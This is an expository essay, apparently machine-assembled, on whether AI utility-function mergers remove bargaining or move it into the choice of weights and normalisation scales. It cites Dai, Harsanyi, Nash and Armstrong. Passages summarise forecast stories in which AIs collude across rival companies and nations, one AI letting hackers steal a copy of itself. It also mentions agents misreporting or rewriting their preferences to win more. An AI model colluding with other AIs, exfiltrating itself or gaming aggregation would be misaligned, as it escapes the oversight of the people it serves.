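# Does merging two agents' utility functions remove bargaining, or move it to the choice of weights?

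## What a merger is and what the objection says

In decision theory and in writing on advanced AI, a merger replaces two agents with a single successor that takes over the resources of both and acts on a combination of their goals. The idea is appealing because two agents with different goals otherwise have to use up resources fighting, trading or monitoring each other. Critics object that the agents must first agree on how much weight the successor will give to each one's goals, and that they will disagree about this for the same reasons they disagreed before.

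### A small example

Two agents, A and B, have one unit of a resource to divide. A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x.

An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and gambles with higher average numbers. Let A's utility be √x and B's √(1 − x), where x is A's share of the resource. The square root means that each extra bit of the resource matters less than the one before, and it also fixes A's attitude to risk. A sure quarter of the resource has utility √0.25 = 0.5, and a coin toss between everything and nothing has the same average utility, so A has no preference between them. The numbers get their meaning only from choices like these. Doubling all of A's numbers, or adding 3 to each, would leave A's choices unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. This freedom to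 choose the zero and unit is harmless with only one agent, but it starts to matter when someone adds A's numbers to B's.

If A and B fail to agree, each ends up with a utility of 0.3, the same as from receiving 0.09 of the resource, since √0.09 = 0.3. The conflict wastes the remaining 0.82, for example through war or duplicated work. The pair of utilities (0.3, 0.3) is the disagreement point, or fallback. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which uses bargaining theory to combine parts of a neural network, defines a bargaining problem by the outcomes open to the parties and what each party receives without a deal.

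An agreement is Pareto optimal, in the definition that *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) uses for automated negotiators, if every alternative that helps one agent hurts another. Here every division that uses up the whole resource qualifies, and these divisions together form the Pareto frontier. A few points on it, with the fallback for comparison:

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
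|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A gets 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| A gets 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| A gets 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A gets 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| A gets 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Neither agent will take less than 0.09, so a deal can put x anywhere between 0.09 and 0.91. That range is 0.82 wide, the same amount that the fallback wastes, so A and B have to bargain over how to divide what they save by agreeing.

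A merged successor would choose x to maximise w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x), where w is A's weight, a number between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is B's. If w is one half, the successor divides the resource evenly. If w is three quarters, it gives A nine tenths, which is almost the most that B would concede.

The weighted sum comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) traces it to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi and shows that it works only for parties who have the same beliefs about the world.

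### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised the idea of merging AIs on the SL4 mailing list in July 2008. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two corporations that want to gain from each other and can either trade or merge. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because one side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own ends.

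Dai suggested that two AIs face the same choice without the drawback. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, check during construction that it does so, and hand over all their information and assets. The third AI has no staff with private aims, so there are no recurring agency costs. Dai also thought it much easier to check a new machine while it is being built than to prove what code an existing one is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one agent, a "singleton", remained.

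Dai lists bargaining among the costs of trading and says that merging avoids "some of these" without specifying which, so the post does not claim that bargaining would disappear. The original AIs verify that the new one will optimise the utility function they have agreed on, but the post does not explain how they reach that agreement.

Less than two months later, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described a case in which they would not agree. One AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both will fail if, for example, they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. A successor that simply adds the two utility functions will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, however slim the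 margin. The AI with the slightly harder goal can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge. It would accept close to an even chance of getting its way, but a successor that prefers a coin toss between the two goals to pursuing either one for certain breaks the standard rules of rational choice. In Dai's second example, the two AIs want the same thing but refuse to merge because they start from different beliefs.

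Despite these difficulties, Dai (2019) argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than people do, with merging as the main example. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should hope for law-abiding robots more than for robots with the right values, because if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves. Dai also argued that a safe design might keep an AI out of coalitions that its competitors can join, because an AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not.

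### Bargaining and enforcement

Both consequences depend on merging being easy, which Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, questioned in a comment on the post. Slepnev said that bargaining, meaning deciding how to split the benefit of cooperation, is a big obstacle to cooperation among humans, and that AIs face it too. Slepnev allowed that AIs might be better at bargaining because they will be better at everything, but asked by what mechanism.

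Dai answered that the larger problem is usually enforcement. In big companies people shirk, build empires and create red tape for each other, and the waste grows with the size of the company. Everybody might gain from a deal to stop, but nobody could enforce it. Academics chase publications instead of important problems because a university can count publications but cannot easily measure importance. Better bargaining would not solve either problem. Dai tentatively suggested a mechanism in which AIs that can inspect their own utility functions could feed them into a bargaining rule, a formula that takes the possible outcomes and the disagreement point and picks one outcome.

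Slepnev's examples were two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. Slepnev partly withdrew the last example, reasoning that if both sides knew who would win, they could settle on those terms without fighting, so AIs that are better at establishing such shared knowledge should fight less. Someone replied in the thread that the stronger side might not keep to the settlement. Suppose one country would conquer its neighbour with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if the stronger country loses the roll, it can attack anyway, which raises the neighbour's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99, so the neighbour does better to refuse the roll.

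In another comment, about ten years after Dai's first post, Slepnev had split every conflict into the same two problems: bargaining, which is choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome to aim for, and enforcement, which is getting there without anyone cheating. Slepnev thought enforcement was easy enough for AIs, with a jointly built successor as the simplest way to picture it, but that bargaining was hard. People had repeatedly tried and failed to find a fair way to choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes, and the hardest part was distinguishing bargaining from extortion.

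Dai and Slepnev agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both expect AIs to enforce deals far better than people can, and both see a merger as a way to do this. They disagree about how much trouble remains afterwards. Their examples support different conclusions partly because they come from different settings. Dai's are about large organisations, where salaries and ranks already settle most of who gets what, and the daily problem is getting people to do their part. Slepnev's are about two parties with no authority above them, which is closer to the position of two AIs considering a merger. Even there, as the die example shows, much of what looks like a dispute over terms is a lack of enforcement.

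### Where the conflict goes

Suppose the technical side goes well, so that A and B can read each other's utility functions, they build the successor together, and neither can cheat. They must still choose w, and their interests in that choice are directly opposed, since any rise in w moves some of the resource from B to A. No fact about the world determines what w should be. If B dislikes A's proposal, B can only refuse, and refusal leads to the fallback. The terms will therefore favour whichever agent can better bear the fallback, make it worse for the other, wait longer, or commit itself first, and much the same advantages would have decided an open conflict.

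The agents can argue about more than w. Doubling A's utility numbers before the addition has the same effect as doubling A's weight relative to B's, so an agent that loses the argument over weights can reopen it by arguing over units. An agent can also manipulate its fallback, or disagreement point. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* notes that a player who improves its own disagreement point strengthens its bargaining position. If A could raise its fallback from 0.3 to 0.6, it could turn down any share below 0.36, where before it could turn down only shares below 0.09. An agent that expects to merge therefore has a reason to improve its fallback first. The stakes are also higher than in trade. A trader who strikes a bad deal can hold out for a better one next time, but a merged agent has one set of weights, and the party that did badly no longer exists to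 renegotiate them.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, shows how directly strength can affect the terms of a merger. In it, a leading American AI called Agent-5 and a weaker Chinese AI, called DeepCent after its company, build a successor with a mixture of their values. In *AI 2027 response*, Gatlen doubts that they could, because DeepCent could not tell whether Agent-5 was deceiving it during construction, and because an AI's values may be too entangled with the rest of its network to extract. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that accurately extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values would take Agent-5 more than a year.

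Gatlen suggests a lottery as a substitute. If open competition had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent in control, the two could instead agree to a lottery with a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent. Each AI would double its chance of taking control, and the four-to-one ratio would come from their odds of winning the war they avoided. Gatlen grants that enforcing this agreement would be hard too.

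That ratio is only one possible proposal. If each AI cares only about its own chance of control, DeepCent gains from any deal that gives it more than 10%, and Agent-5 from any deal that gives it more than 40%, so Agent-5's share could fall anywhere between 40% and 90%. Splitting the 50 points that a deal saves equally would give Agent-5 65% and DeepCent 35%, and DeepCent would surely propose this.

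Defenders of merging can point to the same figures. The lottery replaces a 50% chance of mutual destruction with something for both sides, even if it is unfair. Similarly, a merger does not need neutral weights, only weights that both parties prefer to the fallback. In the example with A and B, a weight of three quarters for A leaves B with a tenth of the resource and a utility of 0.32. That is a poor result for B, but it is better than the fallback of 0.3, and nothing goes to waste. The saving also lasts, because a single successor has no rival to guard against, while two separate agents must maintain guards and inspectors and can reopen their terms whenever a new resource turns up or the balance of strength shifts.

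AI Futures Project's story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) contains a merger of roughly this kind. An American AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then joins forces with Deep-1, the AI that in practice already runs the Chinese company. To make sure that neither defects, they form something like a "corporate merger". The result is looser than Dai's single successor, since it consists of hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs working together. The story describes no dispute over the terms of this merger, but it does give terms when two American companies merge. The chief executive of the smaller partner, NeuroMorph, becomes president, the other company's AI becomes the flagship model, and NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the new firm, a figure somebody had to settle on.

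How much that matters depends on how the negotiation goes. If the two sides haggle for a week and then sign, the lost week is small compared with the large and lasting benefit of merging. If each holds out for its preferred end of the range and the talks collapse, A and B are back at 0.3 each.

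## How weights and outcomes determine each other

Harsanyi published the theorem behind the weighted sum in 1955, as part of an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The theorem gives a merged successor a reason to add up its makers' utilities, but it does not determine the weights, and choosing the weights is nearly the same as choosing the outcome. How much A and B can gain or lose from that choice depends on which outcomes are available to them.

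### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi considered individuals who, like A and B, rank gambles by their expected (average) utility. Suppose the group also ranks gambles this way, and finds two gambles equally good whenever all the individuals do. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this with an example about fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, but both like bananas best and coconuts least. Suppose Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana and a 0.4 chance of a coconut. Her utility for an apple is then 0.6. Suppose Bob's utility for a strawberry, measured in the same way, is 0.5. On the group's scale, let a banana each be worth 1 and a coconut each be worth 0. The question is how good it is for the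 group if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

Suppose one coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts, and another decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. In either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them cares which toss they get, so the group should not care either. It follows that an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth as much together as they are separately, when the other person has a coconut.

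That step is why Ann's and Bob's contributions are added, and the rest is arithmetic. As long as Bob has a coconut, only Ann's view counts, so an apple for Ann is worth 0.6 times as much as a banana for Ann. If the group values a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob at 0.7, the apple contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob must then be worth 0.3, because the two values have to add up to 1. Bob's strawberry contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

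The weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Ann's weight is how good the group thinks it is for Ann to get the best fruit and Bob the worst, and the proof does not determine that number. Harsanyi imagined a moral observer who already has a view on such outcomes. A and B have no such observer; their successor does not exist yet and will have whatever view they build into it.

Harsanyi's original conditions allow negative weights, which would make the group favour an outcome because somebody dislikes it. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists extra conditions that constrain the weights. If the group always finds a gamble at least as good when every member does, no weight is negative. If the group also prefers a gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive. And if each member cares about some choice that leaves all the others indifferent,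 only one set of weights fits the group's preferences, up to a common scale factor. But this last result assumes that the group already has preferences, whereas A and B are still arguing about what the successor should prefer.

One way to fix the weights is to require that the ranking not change when individuals swap utility levels with each other, a condition that d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) add in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. This makes all the weights equal, but it assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one individual as for another, and two agents with separately constructed utility functions have no such common scale. The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to Harsanyi's argument. Sen wanted the weights to be fixed "independently of the utility functions to be aggregated" (quoted in Mongin 1994), which Harsanyi's version cannot do because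 it starts from one given utility function for each person.

Later work has extended the weighted-sum result without determining the weights. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) deals with individuals who each have a set of utility functions because they are undecided about some comparisons. For any choice of one function from each individual's set, the group must have a utility function that is essentially a weighted sum of the chosen functions, but the result does not specify the weights. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people and concludes that the AI should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities "for some set of scalars". When two agents negotiate a merger, the choice of those scalars is all they have to bargain over.

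### Each outcome has its own weight

In the running example, A's utility is √x and B's is √(1 − x). The squares of these utilities add up to 1, so the Pareto frontier is a quarter circle on a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical.

All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum means a line farther from the origin. The successor picks the point on the quarter circle that lies on the farthest of these lines. The line is tangent to the curve there, and an arrow that goes w to the right and 1 − w up is perpendicular to both.

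At any point on the frontier, A can gain utility only if B loses some. When A has a quarter of the resource, a small gain for A reduces B's utility by about 0.58 times as much. A successor that valued one unit of A's utility at more than 0.58 units of B's would move some of the resource to A, and one that valued it at less would move some to B. The successor keeps this division only if w/(1 − w) = 0.58, which makes A's weight 0.37. In general, w = √x / (√x + √(1 − x)), where x is A's share of the resource.

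| A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Cost to B of one unit for A | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.18 | 0.76 |

Both agents would accept any share for A between 0.09 and 0.91, so they would accept any weight for A between 0.24 and 0.76. Outside that range, one of them would refuse. For example, A would refuse a weight of 0.1 because it would get only about 1% of the resource and a utility of 0.11.

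On this frontier, A and B gain nothing by bargaining over weights instead of shares. If A knows that a weight of 0.63 gives it three quarters of the resource, A will bargain as hard for that weight as for that share. Near the middle of the range, each percentage point of weight adds two percentage points to an agent's share.

### The weights behind the Nash rule

A and B might agree to use a bargaining rule to choose the point. The best known is the Nash rule, which maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. The resulting point is on the frontier, so choosing it also fixes a weight.

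Call the gains g for A and h for B. Consider a tiny move along the frontier that raises A's utility by a and lowers B's by b. The product g × h goes up by a × h and down by b × g. At the point where the product is largest, these two changes must cancel, so a × h = b × g. A successor with weight w will stay at the same point only if its own gain and loss cancel, so w × a = (1 − w) × b. Putting the two equations together gives

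w / (1 − w) = h / g.

Each party's weight is therefore inversely proportional to that party's gain. Because the weights add up to 1, A's weight is h / (g + h).

When both agents have a fallback of 0.3, the Nash rule divides the resource equally, each agent gains 0.41, and the weights are equal. If A's fallback is 0.6 instead, the Nash rule gives A about 65% of the resource. A then gains 0.21 and B gains 0.29, so A's weight is 0.29/0.50, or 0.58.

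The party with the smaller gain has the larger weight, which makes the two weighted gains equal: 0.58 × 0.21 and 0.42 × 0.29 are both about 0.12. Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), credits the general result to a 1969 paper by Lloyd Shapley. Among rules whose outcome doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, only the Nash rule always picks a point that, after suitable rescaling of the utilities, both maximises their sum and makes them equal.

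The Nash weights can differ from one half even when both fallbacks are the same. Rachmilevitch studies two players who divide a pie and each get zero utility if they fail to agree. Let A's utility be the square root of A's share, as before, and let B's be the fourth root of B's share. The Nash rule gives A two thirds of the pie, which corresponds to a weight of 0.48 on A's utility. Equal weights would give A 69%, and equal utilities would give A 62%. Rachmilevitch proves that with two players the Nash outcome always lies between the equal-we
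ights and equal-utilities outcomes, because the formula for the Nash weights gives more weight to whoever is gaining less.

Calculating these weights requires knowing the gains, which requires knowing the outcome. So A and B would have to use the Nash rule to find the outcome first, then calculate the weights from it.

### When the exact weights matter

The quarter circle makes every small change in the weights count. Other frontiers behave quite differently.

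Suppose A and B have only three options, with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.95), A's listed first. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.95. The successor chooses the third option for any w between 0.05 and 0.95, so A and B could pick a weight almost at random and get the same result. If each would get 0.3 without a deal, A could in principle still demand a lottery between the first and third options that leaves B with just 0.3. But this would risk the whole deal to raise A's utility only from 0.95 to 0.98, while lowering B's by 0.65.

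Now suppose utility is proportional to the resource, so that A's utility is x and B's is 1 − x. The frontier is a straight line. If A's weight is above one half, moving any amount of the resource from B to A raises the weighted sum, so the successor gives A everything, whether the weight is 0.51 or 0.99. If A's weight is below one half, B gets everything. As long as each agent would get something without a deal, no weight other than one half is acceptable to both. At one half, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, including those that leave one agent with nothing. Dai's AIs that want paperclips and staples have this kind of problem.

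A and B can fix this by setting the weight at one half and adding a tie-breaking rule, such as "if all divisions are equally good, give A 40%". Or they can hold a lottery with agreed odds before the merger to decide which of two utility functions the successor will have.

Both repairs work, but A and B must now bargain over the 40% or the odds instead of the weight, because only one weight is workable.

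Side payments can also make a frontier straight. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, another LessWrong post, Alice and Bob divide tokens that are worth $1 in total to Alice and $1 billion to Bob. If they cannot pay each other, the Nash rule gives each of them half the tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If they can, Bob could take all the tokens and pay Alice $500 million, which would leave him no worse off and her far richer. If each of them values every extra dollar equally, the frontier becomes a straight line, and the only workable weights are those that count a dollar to Alice the same as a dollar to Bob.

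A successor with those weights would give Bob the tokens, and hardly anyone would object. One commenter and the post's author agreed on what to do with the tokens but disagreed about how to divide the payment, a difference of hundreds of millions of dollars. The commenter thought an equal split unfairly ignored Bob's far greater ability to turn tokens into money. The author replied that the two have equal claims to the billion dollars because it cannot exist unless both agree.

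### Weights as a record of the bargain

A critic could say that weights merely describe a bargain the parties have already struck. If the frontier never curves inward, every point on it maximises some weighted sum, so one can find weights afterwards to fit whichever point A and B agree on. A and B can calculate the Nash weights, for example, only once they know the outcome.

For a single decision, the criticism is correct. If A and B have one resource to divide and know what they want to do with it, they could write "A gets 65%" into the successor and leave out the utility functions. But a successor that replaces two agents will make many decisions, and A and B cannot list them all in advance. The weights determine what it does in the cases they did not discuss.

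Fixed weights can also produce better results than settling each case separately. Suppose the successor will face two decisions. In the first, it can give A 10 units of utility or B 2. In the second, it can give A 2 or B 10. If A and B bargained over each decision separately, and both got nothing if they failed to agree, the Nash rule would have them toss a coin each time, and each would expect a total of 5 + 1 = 6. A successor with equal weights favors A in the first decision and B in the second, so each gets 10.

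Any weight for A between one sixth and five sixths leads to the same two choices as equal weights. Each decision alone has a straight frontier, where the agents can argue only about the split, but the two together have a frontier with a corner at (10, 10), where the exact weights hardly matter. This is a substantial point in favour of merging, because agents with different goals will often care most about different things. The point is weaker when both agents want the same scarce resource for everything they do. It also depends on both decisions arising. If only the first does, A gets 10 and B gets nothing.

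If A and B choose weights without considering their fallbacks, they can also miss a deal that would benefit both. In the running example, equal weights split the resource equally, giving each agent a utility of 0.71. But suppose A can get a utility of 0.8 without a deal, equivalent to 64% of the resource, while B's fallback is still 0.3. A deal would still save 27% of the resource, but A would do better to reject an equal split. Both agents gain only if A's weight is between 0.57 and 0.76.

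A and B could keep the equal weights and add a guarantee that neither will end up below its fallback. The successor would then give A 64% of the resource, as it would if A's weight were 0.57. The guarantee makes the deal possible by effectively raising A's weight, and A needs it only because A is strong. A would still be no better off than without a deal, while B would get everything the deal saves, so A would have good reason to ask for more.

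An agent that expected to make many such deals might accept a rule that sometimes leaves it worse off if it gained on average. That reasoning is weak for a merger, because an agent that hands over all its resources has nothing left to bring to the next deal.

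## Putting two utility functions on one scale

Giving A and B "equal weights" means nothing until they have agreed on the units of their utility numbers. In the running example, a successor that gives each agent a weight of one half divides the resource equally. If B doubles all its numbers, its utility becomes 2√(1 − x). B still makes the same choices, but a successor with equal weights now maximises √x + 2√(1 − x), and A's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A would need a weight of two thirds to get its half back.

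If B added 3 to all its numbers instead, the weighted sum would rise by 1.5 for every division, and the successor would still choose the same one. Only the unit of each function matters here, so A and B need a normalisation, a rule for putting both functions on a common scale. Several such rules exist, and they favour different agents.

### Range and variance

Range normalisation rescales each utility function so that the agent's worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. In the running example, both functions already run from 0 to 1, so the agents divide the resource equally. But the scale depends on the most extreme outcomes, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose the possible outcomes also include a disaster that A rates at −9 and B at 0. A's utilities now span 10 units, so range normalisation divides them by 10, and A's share drops from half to about 1%.

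Variance normalisation uses all the outcomes. It divides each agent's utility function by its standard deviation, which gives both functions the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance of an agent's utilities from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this scale in 2013.

The two scales can lead to different choices. Suppose the successor must build one of four projects, and A and B treat all four as equally likely when they calculate the variance:

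| Project | A's utility | B's utility | Sum, range scale | Sum, variance scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.54 |
| School | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| Mine | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

On the range scale, the successor builds the port, which A likes, but on the variance scale it builds the library, B's favourite. A rates every project at one extreme or the other, so its utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5. B's are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation makes the gap between best and worst 2 for A and 2.54 for B.

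MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) defend the variance scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, but the mathematics is the same for two agents. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as the worst outcome is on the first, so it implies that Sophie should tell the truth. It gives too much influence to a theory that sorts everything into two extremes, as A does with the projects.

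MacAskill and colleagues base their main argument on the principle that every party should have an equal say. An agent that rates all outcomes the same has no effect on how a sum of utilities ranks them, so one can measure an agent's influence by how far its ratings are from uniform. Equal influence then means equal variance if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, or equal range if distance is the largest gap between any two ratings. They prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they grant that it is "not obviously correct". A and B could therefore accept the principle of an equal say and still disagree about the scale.

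The choice between other scales also affects which project is selected. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one should not instead equalise the gap between the best option and the average, which would select the port. A proposal by Amartya Sen amounts here to equalising the gap between the average and the worst option, which would select the library. Both argued that range normalisation has no special claim to fairness. Because A and B know their own ratings, they can work out which scale suits them before they debate principles.

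### What control is worth

An equal say may also be the wrong aim when one side is much stronger. In *Gains from trade* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of a government that rules a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If they normalise their utility functions without regard to power, a large part of the galaxy's output goes to the slug, and the government will never agree to that. Armstrong recalled that colleagues at the institute had looked for a single way to settle negotiations and had made little progress.

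Armstrong's solution scales each party's utility function so that 0 is what the party gets without a deal and 1 is what it would get if it controlled all the other party's decisions. Both parties then maximise the sum of the two functions. Control over the slug would bring the government at most a leaf, so that leaf is worth 1 to the government. The slug could gain a whole galaxy, so the galaxy is worth 1 to the slug. This scaling magnifies the government's utilities and shrinks the slug's, so the government's preferences dominate the sum.

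In the running example, suppose A's fallback is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. Full control would give either agent a utility of 1, a gain of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B. Dividing each agent's utility by its gain gives A about 75% of the resource, compared with about 65% under the Nash rule.

Dai tested the proposal in the comments. Suppose Alice and Carol both value every unit of a resource equally, and Alice owns slightly more. Alice has slightly less to gain from controlling Carol than Carol has from controlling her, so Alice's utility gets slightly more weight and she gets everything. If Carol owned slightly more than Alice, Carol would get everything. Another commenter added that Alice would have to refuse a gift that made both of them richer if it left Carol ahead. Armstrong accepted Dai's calculations and replied that any method that maximises a sum will go to one end of a straight frontier.

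Armstrong also accepted that a party could end up worse off than without a deal, arguing that it would gain more on average over many encounters with unknown partners. An agent that merges only once can't rely on that average.

### Limits on neutral scales

A theorem on voting helps explain why no scale has won general acceptance. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required a rule to work for any individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all three requirements copy the preferences of one individual, a "dictator".

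The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that the impossibility found with rankings would remain even with utility functions, which also record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for rules that are also continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in one individual's preferences cannot make the group's preferences jump. They also showed that the impossibility disappears without continuity. But a discontinuous rule is awkward for a merger, since a tiny error in measuring A's preferences could give the successor quite different goals.

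Range and variance normalisation avoid dictatorship by letting other options affect how the group ranks a pair. Removing the school from the list of projects changes both agents' standard deviations, and the port now scores higher on the variance scale, by 2.34 to 2.22, even though the school would not have won on either scale. On the range scale, removing the mine makes the port and the library tie. A and B therefore have reason to argue about which options belong on the list.

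For a successor that will make many decisions, the list has to cover everything it might ever be able to do. MacAskill and colleagues show that rescaling separately for each decision can lead to choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. They recommend fixing one scale for all decisions, weighting each possible option by its prior probability. Two agents may disagree about those probabilities, but MacAskill and colleagues reply that differences in belief already cause trouble for every method of combining preferences, so the variance scale adds no new problem. This is a fair comparison between methods, but A and B would still have to agree on the probabilities.

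The theorems' relevance to a merger is debatable. In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) describe a dispute in the 1970s over a version of Arrow's theorem. According to that version, any function that ranks outcomes for a whole society must either compare utilities between people or be dictatorial. Samuelson answered that well-behaved functions without such comparisons exist, and denied that results like Arrow's had much bearing on welfare economics.

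A and B can make a similar reply, because they only need to combine their own two utility functions, while Arrow's conditions apply to a general rule that must handle any preferences. They can agree that one unit of A's utility counts as much as 1.3 units of B's. The theorems do not rule this out, but they also give no reason to choose 1.3 over 1.2, so A and B have to bargain over the number.

### Misreporting and rewriting preferences

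So far A and B have reported their utilities truthfully, but on each of these scales they can have a reason not to. On the range scale, B can lower its rating of the port from 0.1 to 0. The port, the library and the mine then tie, and if a lottery breaks the tie, B's expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.37.

The same reasoning pushes agents towards reporting 1 for every option above some cut-off and 0 for every option below it. The result is approval voting, in which voters mark the options they find acceptable. Approval voting can work well with many voters, because the option with the most marks is usually one that many people like. With two voters it may not help. If A marks the port and the mine and B marks the library, no project gets two marks.

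Other reassuring results depend on large numbers too. *Preference intensity representation* proves that when strategic voters overstate their preferences, voting rules with the same most extreme ballots become equivalent in large elections, but not in small ones. Pivato's *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013) shows that in a large enough population, even very rough comparisons of utility often lead to a choice close to the best one. Two agents are too few for the errors in such comparisons to average out.

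Variance normalisation resists exaggeration better. If an agent pushes its ratings to the extremes, their variance increases and normalisation shrinks them again. In effect, each agent has a fixed amount of influence to spread over the options. If it has no idea which options will be close rivals, it does best to spread that influence according to its true preferences.

That defence fails once an agent can predict which options will be in contention. Suppose A knows B's ratings and sees that the library will narrowly beat the port. A can report 1 for the port, 0 for the library, and 0.5 for both the school and the mine. The school rating is false, but it leaves A more of its budget for the contest between the port and the library. The port now scores 3.08 against 2.68 for the school and 2.54 for the library, so A gets a utility of 1 instead of 0. If B replies with the mirror image of A's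 report, all four projects tie and the reports no longer help choose between them. Two agents that have studied each other before a merger are likely to know which options are in contention.

Armstrong's scale can favour an agent that seems easily satisfied. In another of Dai's examples, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values the first unit as much as Alice does, the next 0.9 a ninth as much per unit, and anything beyond that not at all. Controlling Alice would raise Bob's utility by only 0.1, so the scale multiplies Bob's utilities by ten. Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1. An agent with Alice's preferences would therefore get more of the resource by reporting Bob's preferences instead.

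If A can inspect B's code, B cannot lie, but it could still rewrite its utility function before the inspection so that it truly gets nothing from the port. This change serves B's original preferences for the same reason the lie would. One of Armstrong's commenters expected that if everyone had to use Armstrong's scale, agents would alter their utility functions to attract transfers and seek out partners who would be forced to hand over resources. The commenter expected these efforts to consume a growing share of all resources, a kind of waste that merging is supposed to prevent. An inspection could catch some rewriting if it covered B's past versions as well as its present one.

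### Training one model for several parties

AI developers face a related problem when they train one model on the preferences of several groups. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the people giving feedback have reason to behave strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

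In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how beneficial this would be. They used Llama-2 7B, a small language model, and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. In a second test, one group wanted high-quality summaries and the other wanted summaries that were faithful to the original text. Each group had a reward model, a program that scores answers according to the group's taste, and the researchers put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied the relative sizes of the groups (3:7, 5:5 and 7:3) and chose the model that maximised the total score, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

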